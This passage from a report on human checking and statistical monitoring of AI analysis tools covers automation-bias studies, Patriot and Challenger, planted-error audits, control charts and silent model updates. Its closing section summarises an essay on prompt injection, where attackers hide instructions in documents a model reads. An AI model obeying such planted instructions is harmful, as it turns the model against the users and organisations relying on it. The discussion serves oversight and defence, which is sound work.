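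Long runs of correct output also weaken attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

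Every radiologist saw the ten good suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop those suggestions caused. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), provides more direct evidence. It found that people accepted more errors from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied.

### What reviewers miss

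The escape rate is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If 5 per cent of a tool's outputs are wrong and reviewers miss 30 per cent of those errors, the escape rate is 1.5 per cent, or 150 errors in 10,000 outputs. If reviewers miss 80 per cent of the same tool's errors, the escape rate is 4 per cent, or 400 errors.

A better tool does not always make up for worse checking. Suppose a new version makes errors in 2 per cent of outputs, and reviewers relax until they miss 80 per cent of those errors. Undetected errors then remain in 1.6 per cent of outputs, slightly more than with the old tool and careful reviewers.

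The errors that get through are also mostly the plausible ones. A language model tends to produce what people usually write about a subject, so many of its errors fit what a reader expects, and readers look hardest at what surprises them. The nonexistent football match in the West Midlands Police intelligence was an error of this kind. With invented figures, the 150 escaped errors might break down like this:

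| Kind of error | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Share that reviewers miss | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 250 | 10% | 25 |
| Plausible | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| All | 500 | 30% | 150 |

Users report obvious errors, so suppliers tend to fix those first. If the supplier removed all 250 obvious errors, the tool's error rate would halve, but the number of errors that reviewers miss would fall only from 150 to 125. The share they miss would rise from 30 to 50 per cent, although they were working exactly as before. A manager who saw only that percentage might wrongly conclude that the reviewers had become careless.

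### From the general public to West Point

Before language models came into wide use, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias with a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to make ten decisions, each within seconds, about whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After most decisions, participants received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

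People with the least AI background, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience combined, changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after advice from the AI. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But these rates count every change of answer, including sensible changes after good advice. There were also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

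In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials.

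Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot establish this, as its authors accept. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians had answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians did barely better than chance, so they had more reason to take advice.

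Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent otherwise), although the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A supplier's claims about testing could have a similar effect on analysts.

### Professionals checking language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the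 others scored 84.9 per cent. Since only half of the first group's recommendations contained planted errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average difference of 11.6 percentage points.

Twenty hours of instruction did not protect the doctors from bad advice, even when they were free to ignore the model. The trial does not show that the course was useless, because both groups had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse.

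Citations can both help and mislead the same reader. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. With the model's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

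Doctors were more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one. In cases where the doctor was right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer in its citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it.

These numbers are small, and some doctors may have read a source generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Trusting a supported answer was also usually sensible. The model was right on 93 per cent of questions where most of the doctors who rated it found a supporting citation, and on 66 per cent of the rest. Still, the doctors who gave up correct answers had looked at the source, which is normally what people mean when they tell someone to check an answer. To check an important claim, an analyst also has to look for evidence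 against it.

The experiment closest to an intelligence analyst's work is probably in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). PhD-level specialists checked claims in long AI-written research reports on questions they had proposed themselves. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest and told the specialists that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. The specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly. In the published test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors. Even if the specialists misjudged all 23 of the others, they must have missed at least 33 planted errors, or 28 per cent. An analyst can therefore miss 30 per cent of errors without being lazy.

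The specialists did much better when an AI checker reviewed the same claims and they compared the evidence on each side wherever it disagreed with the current verdict. Their accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent after one round and 90.9 per cent after three, with a stronger checker each time. In the first round, the checker was wrong about 23 claims that the specialists had judged correctly, and it misled them on four. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims repeatedly, and much of it may have come from better checkers, so a weak second tool would not necessarily help.

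Among the training and interface changes in these studies, asking people to commit to a judgement and then weigh contrary evidence worked best. Adding explanations is less dependable, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

None of these experiments used working intelligence analysts. Like analysts, the doctors have professional knowledge and responsibility for the result, but they worked on short questions with known answers. Analysts often have conflicting reports, sources who may be lying and a supervisor waiting for the draft. Their miss rates could easily be higher, so an agency should measure the rates of its own analysts.

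### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, traces the errors to much earlier decisions. He explains that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

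The Army changed its mind in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Scud missiles that arrived too fast for a person to control each step. After the war, the Army was confident in the system, so it reduced training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, a member of the investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

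Patriot classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check the target before the system fired. This safeguard contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile where the track had been, and the interceptor's own seeker locked on to the F-18.

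An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley objected that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Their courses had been mostly rote drills, and their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system.

The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the courses much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the same kinds of errors were still occurring in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

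Hawley also doubts that any amount of training can make people good at watching for rare errors. A general asked him how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which Hawley considers unrealistic to expect of anyone. An analyst who reads hundreds of correct summaries to find one bad one does a milder version of the same task.

### Does the comparison with Aegis isolate training?

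The Navy's Aegis system, which the Vincennes carried, can also identify, track and fire at targets without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Army and Navy used these similar systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and warned in its training material that the equipment could fail. The report concludes that an organisation's policies can make automation bias more or less likely.

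That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison does not isolate training as the cause, because the services also differed in doctrine, staffing and the threats they faced. In a 2005 review cited in the CSET report, the Defense Science Board blamed Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating philosophy. Nobody can calculate whether one approach was safer, because there were so few accidents and there is no count of the correct decisions made with each system.

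The Navy training manual in the report dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. It is therefore not evidence of how the Navy trained that crew, and the accident may have influenced its contents. Under the manual's rules, crews who are short of time must treat an aircraft as hostile if it does not return the correct identification signal, so sailors who learn to distrust the equipment can still shoot down a harmless aircraft.

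To isolate the effect of training, the Army would have to assign crews at random to two courses and test them with the same system on the same simulated tracks. An agency could run a similar test with 40 analysts and a set of old cases.

The comparison applies only partly to language models. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave in conditions unlike its training data. A Patriot crew could, in principle, learn exactly when the system was likely to be wrong. An analyst's knowledge of a language model's weak points is less certain and may be out of date after the next update.

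### Directive 203 and what practitioners want to change

American intelligence agencies already have rules for checking analysis. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. The directive also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent.

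A language model can imitate all of this. It can write "likely" when nobody has estimated a probability, or add an alternative explanation that no analyst has considered. The directive has agencies evaluate finished products against its standards, but an evaluator who sees only the text cannot tell which judgements a person made.

Experienced cyber-intelligence professionals named hallucination and the difficulty of checking output as the main barriers to using language models, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research. They rated their familiarity with the models at a median of 2 out of 5. Analysts who spoke to Dstl compared working with some AI tools to "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

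The same review recommends treating the model as a source that needs validation. This is a good habit as long as nobody counts the model as an additional source. If the model summarises one agent's report, the analyst still has only that report as evidence, however many times the claim appears.

A researcher at the US National Intelligence University argued in June 2026 that generative AI influences an analysis before there is any claim to check, because it helps to frame the question and propose hypotheses, whereas earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data. AI may also steer analysts towards mainstream interpretations, and junior staff may learn less if they ask a model instead of a mentor. The researcher wants agencies to separate AI contributions from human ones and record the prompts, require dissent and alternative analysis, use several models, teach analysts about AI's limits,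 and keep audit logs.

The point about framing is the most important, because checking every sentence of a draft cannot reveal a hypothesis the draft leaves out. Analysts can guard against this by taking ten minutes to write down their own hypotheses before they open the tool. The case for more teaching is weaker, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may make some of the same ones.

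### A checking procedure and its cost

A workable procedure has four parts. The costs below are for an invented unit of 20 analysts who use a language model to draft 100 assessments a month, each with 20 factual claims.

| Part | Monthly work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim sourcing | 2,000 claims at three minutes each | 100 |
| Disclosure of AI use | 100 notes at five minutes each | 8 |
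| Independent review | Ten high-stakes assessments at four hours each | 40 |
| Planted errors | 100 errors at 20 minutes each to write, log and remove | 33 |
| Total | | 181 |

The total is more than a month's work for one full-time analyst. The tool therefore has to save nearly two hours on each assessment before the unit gains any time. A manager who counts the time saved on drafting but not the time spent on checking will overestimate the tool's value.

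**Claim-by-claim sourcing.** The analyst opens the passage behind each claim and records whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. The analyst also searches for reports that contradict the few claims on which the main judgement depends. Three minutes per claim is enough only when the tool links to the right passage. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 research claims, or about 25 minutes each, including later rounds of review.

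**Disclosure of AI use.** A short disclosure note lists the tool and its version, the prompts, what the tool did and how many claims the analyst checked. The supervisor can use it to decide how to review the work, since a machine translation and a machine-written judgement need different checks. Analysts may hide their use of the tool if readers discount work that carries a note, so managers should not treat disclosure as an admission of poor work.

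Independent review is for assessments that could lead to an arrest, a strike or a public accusation. The reviewer receives the question and the source reports first, writes a short answer without using the same tool, and only then reads the draft. This order lets the reviewer notice reports missing from the draft and alternatives that were rejected. The review delays the assessment by at least half a day, so the unit must decide in advance which cases can wait and who may waive the review.

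The unit plants known errors in some drafts and counts how many the analysts catch. Suppose they catch 70 of 100 planted errors and, in the same month, find 70 real errors among the 2,000 claims. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they also caught 70 per cent of the real errors. There were therefore about 100 real errors, of which the analysts missed about 30, so the escape rate is about 1.5 per cent of claims.

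This estimate is rough. With 30 of 100 planted errors missed, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 22 and 40 per cent, and the number of escaped errors between about 20 and 47. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The best errors to plant are ones the tool made in earlier months. Huang and colleagues modelled their planted errors on real failures, such as misattributed sources and conclusions broader than the evidence.

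The results are a poor measure of any one analyst's performance because each analyst sees only five planted errors a month. Someone who normally misses 30 per cent of them has about a one in six chance of missing three or more. In a unit of 20 such analysts, about three would do that badly each month by chance. Managers should tell staff that planted errors exist and use the results to judge the procedure, not to punish people.

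It is also useful to record analysts' doubts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They gave planted errors an average agreement score of 2.73, against 3.85 for correct outputs, but rarely revised their own ratings. A form with only "accept" and "reject" options would miss this partial warning. An "unsure" option is easy to add, but someone needs time to look into the answers.

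Planting errors is dangerous because a false claim might reach a decision-maker. The unit should plant them only in a separate review copy, keep urgent work out of the exercise, and have the software block release until it has restored the original text. A second person should compare the released version with the original. If the unit cannot guarantee these safeguards, it should run the exercise on old cases, although analysts who know they are being tested will probably pay more attention than usual.

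A unit that cannot spare 181 hours should reduce the sourcing work before reducing the independent review. Checking the five most important claims in each assessment, plus three others chosen at random, would take 40 hours a month instead of 100. The random claims are essential because analysts who choose every claim themselves will tend to miss plausible-looking errors.

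## Monitoring the tool in use

An AI-assisted analysis tool makes more errors in some weeks than in others, even when nothing about the tool, the data or the analysts has changed. A manager who investigates every bad week will waste time on chance variation, but ignoring them all would mean missing real faults. Simple charts that factories have used for about a century distinguish chance variation from real faults fairly well, but many AI tools run without any monitoring of this kind. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), only 9 per cent of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

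### Common causes and special causes

Walter Shewhart, an American physicist who studied factory production in the 1920s, developed the charts. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) explains that he divided variation into two types. Common-cause variation is part of the process and appears even under stable conditions. Special-cause variation comes from a specific factor outside the normal process, which people can find and remove.

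*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to a tool that forecasts patients' blood pressure. The forecasts will always miss by a few points because blood pressure fluctuates, and this is acceptable as long as the misses stay within the manufacturer's specification. But if the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, this changes the link between a patient's medication and their later blood pressure, and the tool gets worse for an identifiable reason.

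Confusing the two types leads to bad management. Suppose a weekly audit normally finds 8 errors. After a week with 12, a manager reprimands the analysts, and the next audit finds 7. The manager will probably credit the reprimand, but the count would have fallen below 12 about nine times in ten without it. If a steady common-cause error rate of 2 per cent is too high, the agency has to change the tool, the data or the checking procedure, because looking for a culprit in one bad week will not lower it.

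### Building a control chart

A control chart shows the error rate over time, with a limit that chance alone will seldom push it past. An analytic unit could build one as follows:

1. Each week, draw 400 outputs at random from those that analysts have already approved. An auditor checks each one against its sources and counts the outputs that contain an error. The chart therefore tracks the escape rate.
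2. Draw a centre line at the baseline, which the unit measured before the tool entered service. Here it is 2 per cent, or 8 errors a week on average.
3. Calculate the standard error, the typical distance between one week's result and the true rate. For a rate *p* and a sample of *n* outputs, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With these figures it is √(0.02 × 0.98/400) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.
4. Draw the upper limit three standard errors above the centre line, the usual distance, which University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* also uses. That puts it at 2 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.1 per cent. Since 4.1 per cent of 400 is 16.4, a week with 17 errors raises the alarm.
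5. Decide in advance who will respond to an alarm, how soon, and whether they may suspend the tool.

Organisations often neglect the last step, monitoring the tool in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was unclear what anyone should do after detecting an anomaly.

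If the true rate stays at 2 per cent, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 300 weeks, or roughly six years, so an alarm deserves a serious response. However, auditing 400 outputs a week at five minutes each takes 33 hours, which is almost a full-time job.

A smaller audit is much less sensitive. With 100 outputs a month, the standard error doubles to 1.4 percentage points and the upper limit rises to 6.2 per cent, so it takes 7 errors to trigger an alarm. A unit that can check only that many outputs should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the tool is working well.

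### Small rises that last

Even the larger audit is poor at detecting small changes. If the true rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the unit will find 12 errors in an average week, well short of the 17 that trigger an alarm. One week's sample raises the alarm only about one time in ten, and the chance that ten weeks will pass without an alarm is more than one in three. If the tool produces 5,000 outputs a week, it will make 500 additional errors in those ten weeks. By contrast, if the rate rises to 5 per cent, the chart raises the alarm in the first week nearly four times in five.

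A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed to detect a small, lasting rise. As SAS's *XCHART Statement* explains, each point on a CUSUM uses all the samples so far, whereas each point on a Shewhart chart uses only one. The unit picks a reference value about midway between the normal count (8) and the count it wants to detect (12), in this case 10. Each week it subtracts 10 from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. It raises the alarm when the total reaches 10.

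| Week | Errors in 400 outputs | Difference from 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | +4 | 5 |
| 4 | 11 | +1 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | +3 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | +5 | 14 |

No week in the table comes near 17 errors, but the running total triggers an alarm in week 6. With these settings, the cumulative chart takes five or six weeks on average to detect a rise to 3 per cent, compared with ten for the control chart. The cumulative chart also gives slightly fewer false alarms.

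Hospitals have used the method for similar problems. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, calculated how often newborns had low scores for general condition in 2001 to 2004, then monitored the births of 2005 against that rate. They designed their chart to detect a 50 per cent rise in the odds of a low score, which is almost the same as a rise in the rate from 2 to 3 per cent. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a test on escalator maintenance records in which a cumulative chart detected a change by the 16th observation, while a Shewhart chart did not detect it at all.

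The unit should keep both charts. A single week with 18 errors triggers an alarm on the control chart but adds only 8 to the running total on the cumulative chart. A unit that finds the cumulative chart too fiddly can use simpler rules for reading the control chart. *Leveraging Real-world Data to Increase Procedure Room Capacity*, a hospital project, lists the usual rules, including eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line and six in a row rising or falling. Each additional rule produces more false alarms.

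### When one error is enough

Both charts count errors but don't measure the harm each error could do. A week with five errors looks better than average, even if one of them was identifying an innocent man as a weapons smuggler. Six Sigma Material, a reference site on quality control, advises against using a chart of proportions where a single defect is unacceptable. An agency should therefore list the types of error that always need a review, such as a wrong identification that could lead to an arrest, and review every instance whatever the charts show.

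The weekly audit will miss most of these errors. If the auditor checks 400 of 5,000 outputs, any particular error has an 8 per cent chance of being in the sample. The agency will more often learn of a serious error from the officer who acted on it or the person it harmed, so those people need an easy way to report it.

Auditing approved outputs also cannot show what the tool failed to flag. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article about British hospitals, suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI has passed as normal. It calls waiting for reports of harm inadequate, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices. Random selection works less well when the target is very rare. In the earlier smuggling example, the tool missed 5 relevant messages among the nearly 98,000 it did not flag. A random sample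 of 400 unflagged messages would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing any of those 5. The force would do better to mix known smuggling messages into the traffic and count how many the tool flags.

### Seventeen tools at the Mayo Clinic

Few organisations have published what they found when they monitored AI tools in daily use. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 tools that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built to process medical scans. Together, the tools run more than 10,000 times a week. The team released the first tool in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in 2024. Until then, it often learned from radiologists' complaints that results were missing.

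Some of the most useful findings came from a weekly count of how often each tool ran. The count dropped to zero for two tools. The first still worked, but staff had changed the description attached to a type of brain scan, so the software no longer recognised the scans and sent none to the tool. The second had been cut off by a change to the computer system, and the team retired it because a replacement already existed.

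A third tool, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing to produce any output. Specialists then had to draw the outlines themselves, which raised the median time per case from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported the failures, but each case looked unique and nobody could see a pattern. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5 per cent. When the team examined a year's cases together, it found that most failures involved the very large images and thin slices from a new type of scanner. The team stopped sending such images to the tool and built a new model for them.

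An alarm can result from a user's mistake rather than a fault in the tool. Use of another tool suddenly jumped because one new user was mistakenly approving its results while looking for a different tool's output. The team explained the difference between the two tools to the user and improved its training material.

The team's account of its own work deals mostly with whether the tools ran and whether people used them. The team learns of wrong outputs mainly from staff reports, and it can compare outputs with corrected versions for only three tools. An intelligence unit that copied the system would detect a broken connection quickly but could miss a gradual rise in false statements.

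The Mayo system's alerts for new kinds of input are worth copying. It sends one when, for example, it receives images from a scanner model it has not seen before. A police force could do the same for a new language or file format, or chart the weekly share of handwritten documents. These checks need no auditor because nobody has to know the right answers. But Feng and colleagues point out that the right answer for an input can change while the inputs stay the same. If smugglers start using "oranges" to mean rifles, messages about oranges will look the same as before.

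### Silent updates

The supplier can also change the model without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered version names, but only five documented a way to keep using one fixed version. Many customers instead use a general name that points to whichever version the company currently prefers. Only two companies published a list showing which version that was. At DeepSeek, one such name covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests.

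Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how well one set of test results lasted. Language models decided whether to invest in start-ups whose pitches were identical except for the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the test three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed their own deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check.

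The bias persisted in every model, including the replacements, though its size and form changed. Similarly, after an update, the tool may keep its old weaknesses while the error rate that the agency measured as a baseline no longer applies.

A good way to detect updates is to run a fixed set of test cases through the tool every week. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases in which the tool's decision differs between two versions. Suppose a unit runs 300 cases twice on the same version and 9 decisions differ. That 3 per cent is common-cause variation, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If 36 decisions differ the following week, the model or its settings have probably changed, and someone should read those 36 cases. Some of the changes may be improvements. The measure also misses new mistakes in the text when the decision stays the same,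 so the unit has to score the text as well.

Without the comparison run, a team can easily mistake random variation for the effect of an update. In a small experiment described in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one the next. The article suggests a silent change to the infrastructure as the cause. That is possible, but one failure is weak evidence for it because the model's answers vary from run to run.

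*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning the fixed set whenever the provider, version or settings change, and pausing or going back to the old version if reliability drops materially. Abraham and Bucknall also propose that providers disclose changes to the parts around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters and search functions. An agency should require the same disclosure from its own administrators, who can change a tool's behaviour by rewriting one paragraph of its instructions.

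If the weekly audit gets worse, a few other measurements can narrow down the reason:

| What changed | Decisions on fixed test cases | Mix of inputs | Planted errors that analysts catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model or its settings | Different | Same | Same |
| The incoming material | Same | Usually different | Same |
| Analysts' checking | Same | Same | Fewer |

### Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch

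Detecting a deviation is of little use if the organisation then decides it is normal. Diane Vaughan developed the concept of normalisation of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

The engineers had not expected gas to damage the rings, but they found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. NASA then went through the same cycle many times. Engineers reported a sign of danger, managers formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design, so a series of small steps added up to a large change.

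The evidence was also confusing at the time. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes three kinds of signal. Some were mixed, because a shuttle flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Eventually the signals became routine, and the regular damage seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

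Vaughan also describes a culture of production at NASA, which needed to keep to its schedule to secure its funding from Congress and so halted flights for obvious dangers but not to study ambiguous ones thoroughly. She argues that nobody had to hide the problem, because everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. Through what she calls structural secrecy, the top officials in a four-level review before each launch relied on the project engineers' own analysis, and so passed on its conclusions without testing them. A supervisor who reads only the analyst's note is in much the same position.

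On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, objected that the weather was too cold. According to Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, a refusal to launch below 53°F (12°C) became the vaguer statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes the outcome as a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. Psych Safety's summary of the book says that no one broke a rule or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

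The main objection to this account is that it leaves too little room for personal responsibility, since identifiable people heard a clear warning and overruled it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident in 1986 mostly blamed managers. It found that they kept problems at their own level and accepted growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". According to SmartBrief, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had written a memo about the O-rings less than a year earlier and presented data against the launch, and the day was 15 degrees colder than any previous launch.

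The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 supports Vaughan's explanation. The managers responsible for the Challenger decision had retired or moved to other jobs, but NASA still came to accept another recurring fault, pieces of insulating foam that broke off and hit the shuttle. Days after the accident, the programme manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." The official inquiry into Columbia endorsed Vaughan's explanation for both accidents, but this is not independent confirmation because she worked on the inquiry's staff.

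The two readings are partly compatible. The gradual drift explains why the launch seemed reasonable to the managers, but it does not show that they had no choice. An organisation that wants to avoid the same mistake needs to remember its original standard and give someone the authority to stop a launch when a colleague objects.

### Resetting the baseline

Recalculating a control chart's baseline can repeat NASA's mistake. Suppose the error rate in the weekly audit has been about 3 per cent for months. The alarms are a nuisance and no visible harm has followed, so a manager recalculates the baseline from recent data. The standard error is now 0.85 percentage points and the upper limit is about 5.6 per cent. A week with 20 errors would have raised the alarm before but now counts as normal.

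| Baseline | Upper limit | Errors in 400 outputs that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.1% | 17 |
| 3% | 5.6% | 23 |
| 4% | 6.9% | 28 |

If the true rate later rises to 5 per cent, the original chart would trigger an alarm in about four weeks out of five, but the new one in only about one week in four. The rate could then stay at 5 per cent long enough to justify another reset.

The standard can slip without anyone deciding to lower it. The charting software that University of Minnesota Morris describes can either calculate limits from the data or use a fixed standard. If an assistant updates the chart with the first setting, recent errors will be built into the new limit. Cook and colleagues use counts from previous years to recalculate their limits for how often tools run, which makes sense because the number of scans changes. Recalculating the limit for an error rate in this way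 would be dangerous.

Some resets are legitimate. The unit may have taken on harder material, or the auditors may have started to catch errors that they used to miss. The following rules would allow such changes while preventing drift:

1. Only the senior officer who approved the tool for use may raise a baseline, on written advice from the lead tester. The analysts whose work the chart measures may not, and neither may the manager who has to meet output targets.
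2. Someone must have found the cause of the change. A note that the rate "has been 3 per cent since May" describes the problem without explaining it.
3. The tester measures the new rate with the original method. Twelve weeks of audits, or 4,800 outputs, are enough to estimate a rate of 3 per cent to within about half a point.
4. The officer confirms in writing that the new rate is acceptable for the decisions that depend on the tool, and compares it with the first baseline as well as the latest.
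5. The original limit stays on the chart as a second line, and the new baseline expires after a year unless the officer renews it.

The fourth rule matters most, because a baseline only records what the tool does. Someone still has to decide separately whether that is good enough, and at NASA the record of past damage gradually replaced that decision. If the higher rate comes from one kind of material, such as handwriting, a separate chart for that material is better than a looser limit for everything.

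Lowering a baseline should be easy. If a repair cuts the error rate to 1 per cent, the tester should promptly lower the limit so that 10 errors raise the alarm. With the old limit, the rate could double before the control chart reliably showed it.

### Does the idea fit language models?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to software that uses language models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, argues that companies treat the models' output as reliable although they know it is not. When they let a model act without a check and nothing bad happens, the temporary shortcut becomes standard practice. Rehberger is especially worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. He thinks companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for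 good security. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) shared the essay and asked whether anyone would care before such an attack caused serious economic harm.

The comparison works well for attacks. Unlike an O-ring, an attacker can wait until an organisation has dropped its checks, so a year without an attack may show only that nobody has tried yet.

The comparison with Challenger works less well for ordinary errors. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of about 12 per cent per flight, so it was poor evidence of safety. A tool that runs thousands of times a week can build up a much better record. If auditors check 10,000 outputs and find no grave error, the upper limit on the rate is 0.03 per cent, provided that the work stays the same. Trusting such a record is reasonable. The mistake Rehberger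 describes is counting the absence of complaints as success when nobody has checked the outputs.

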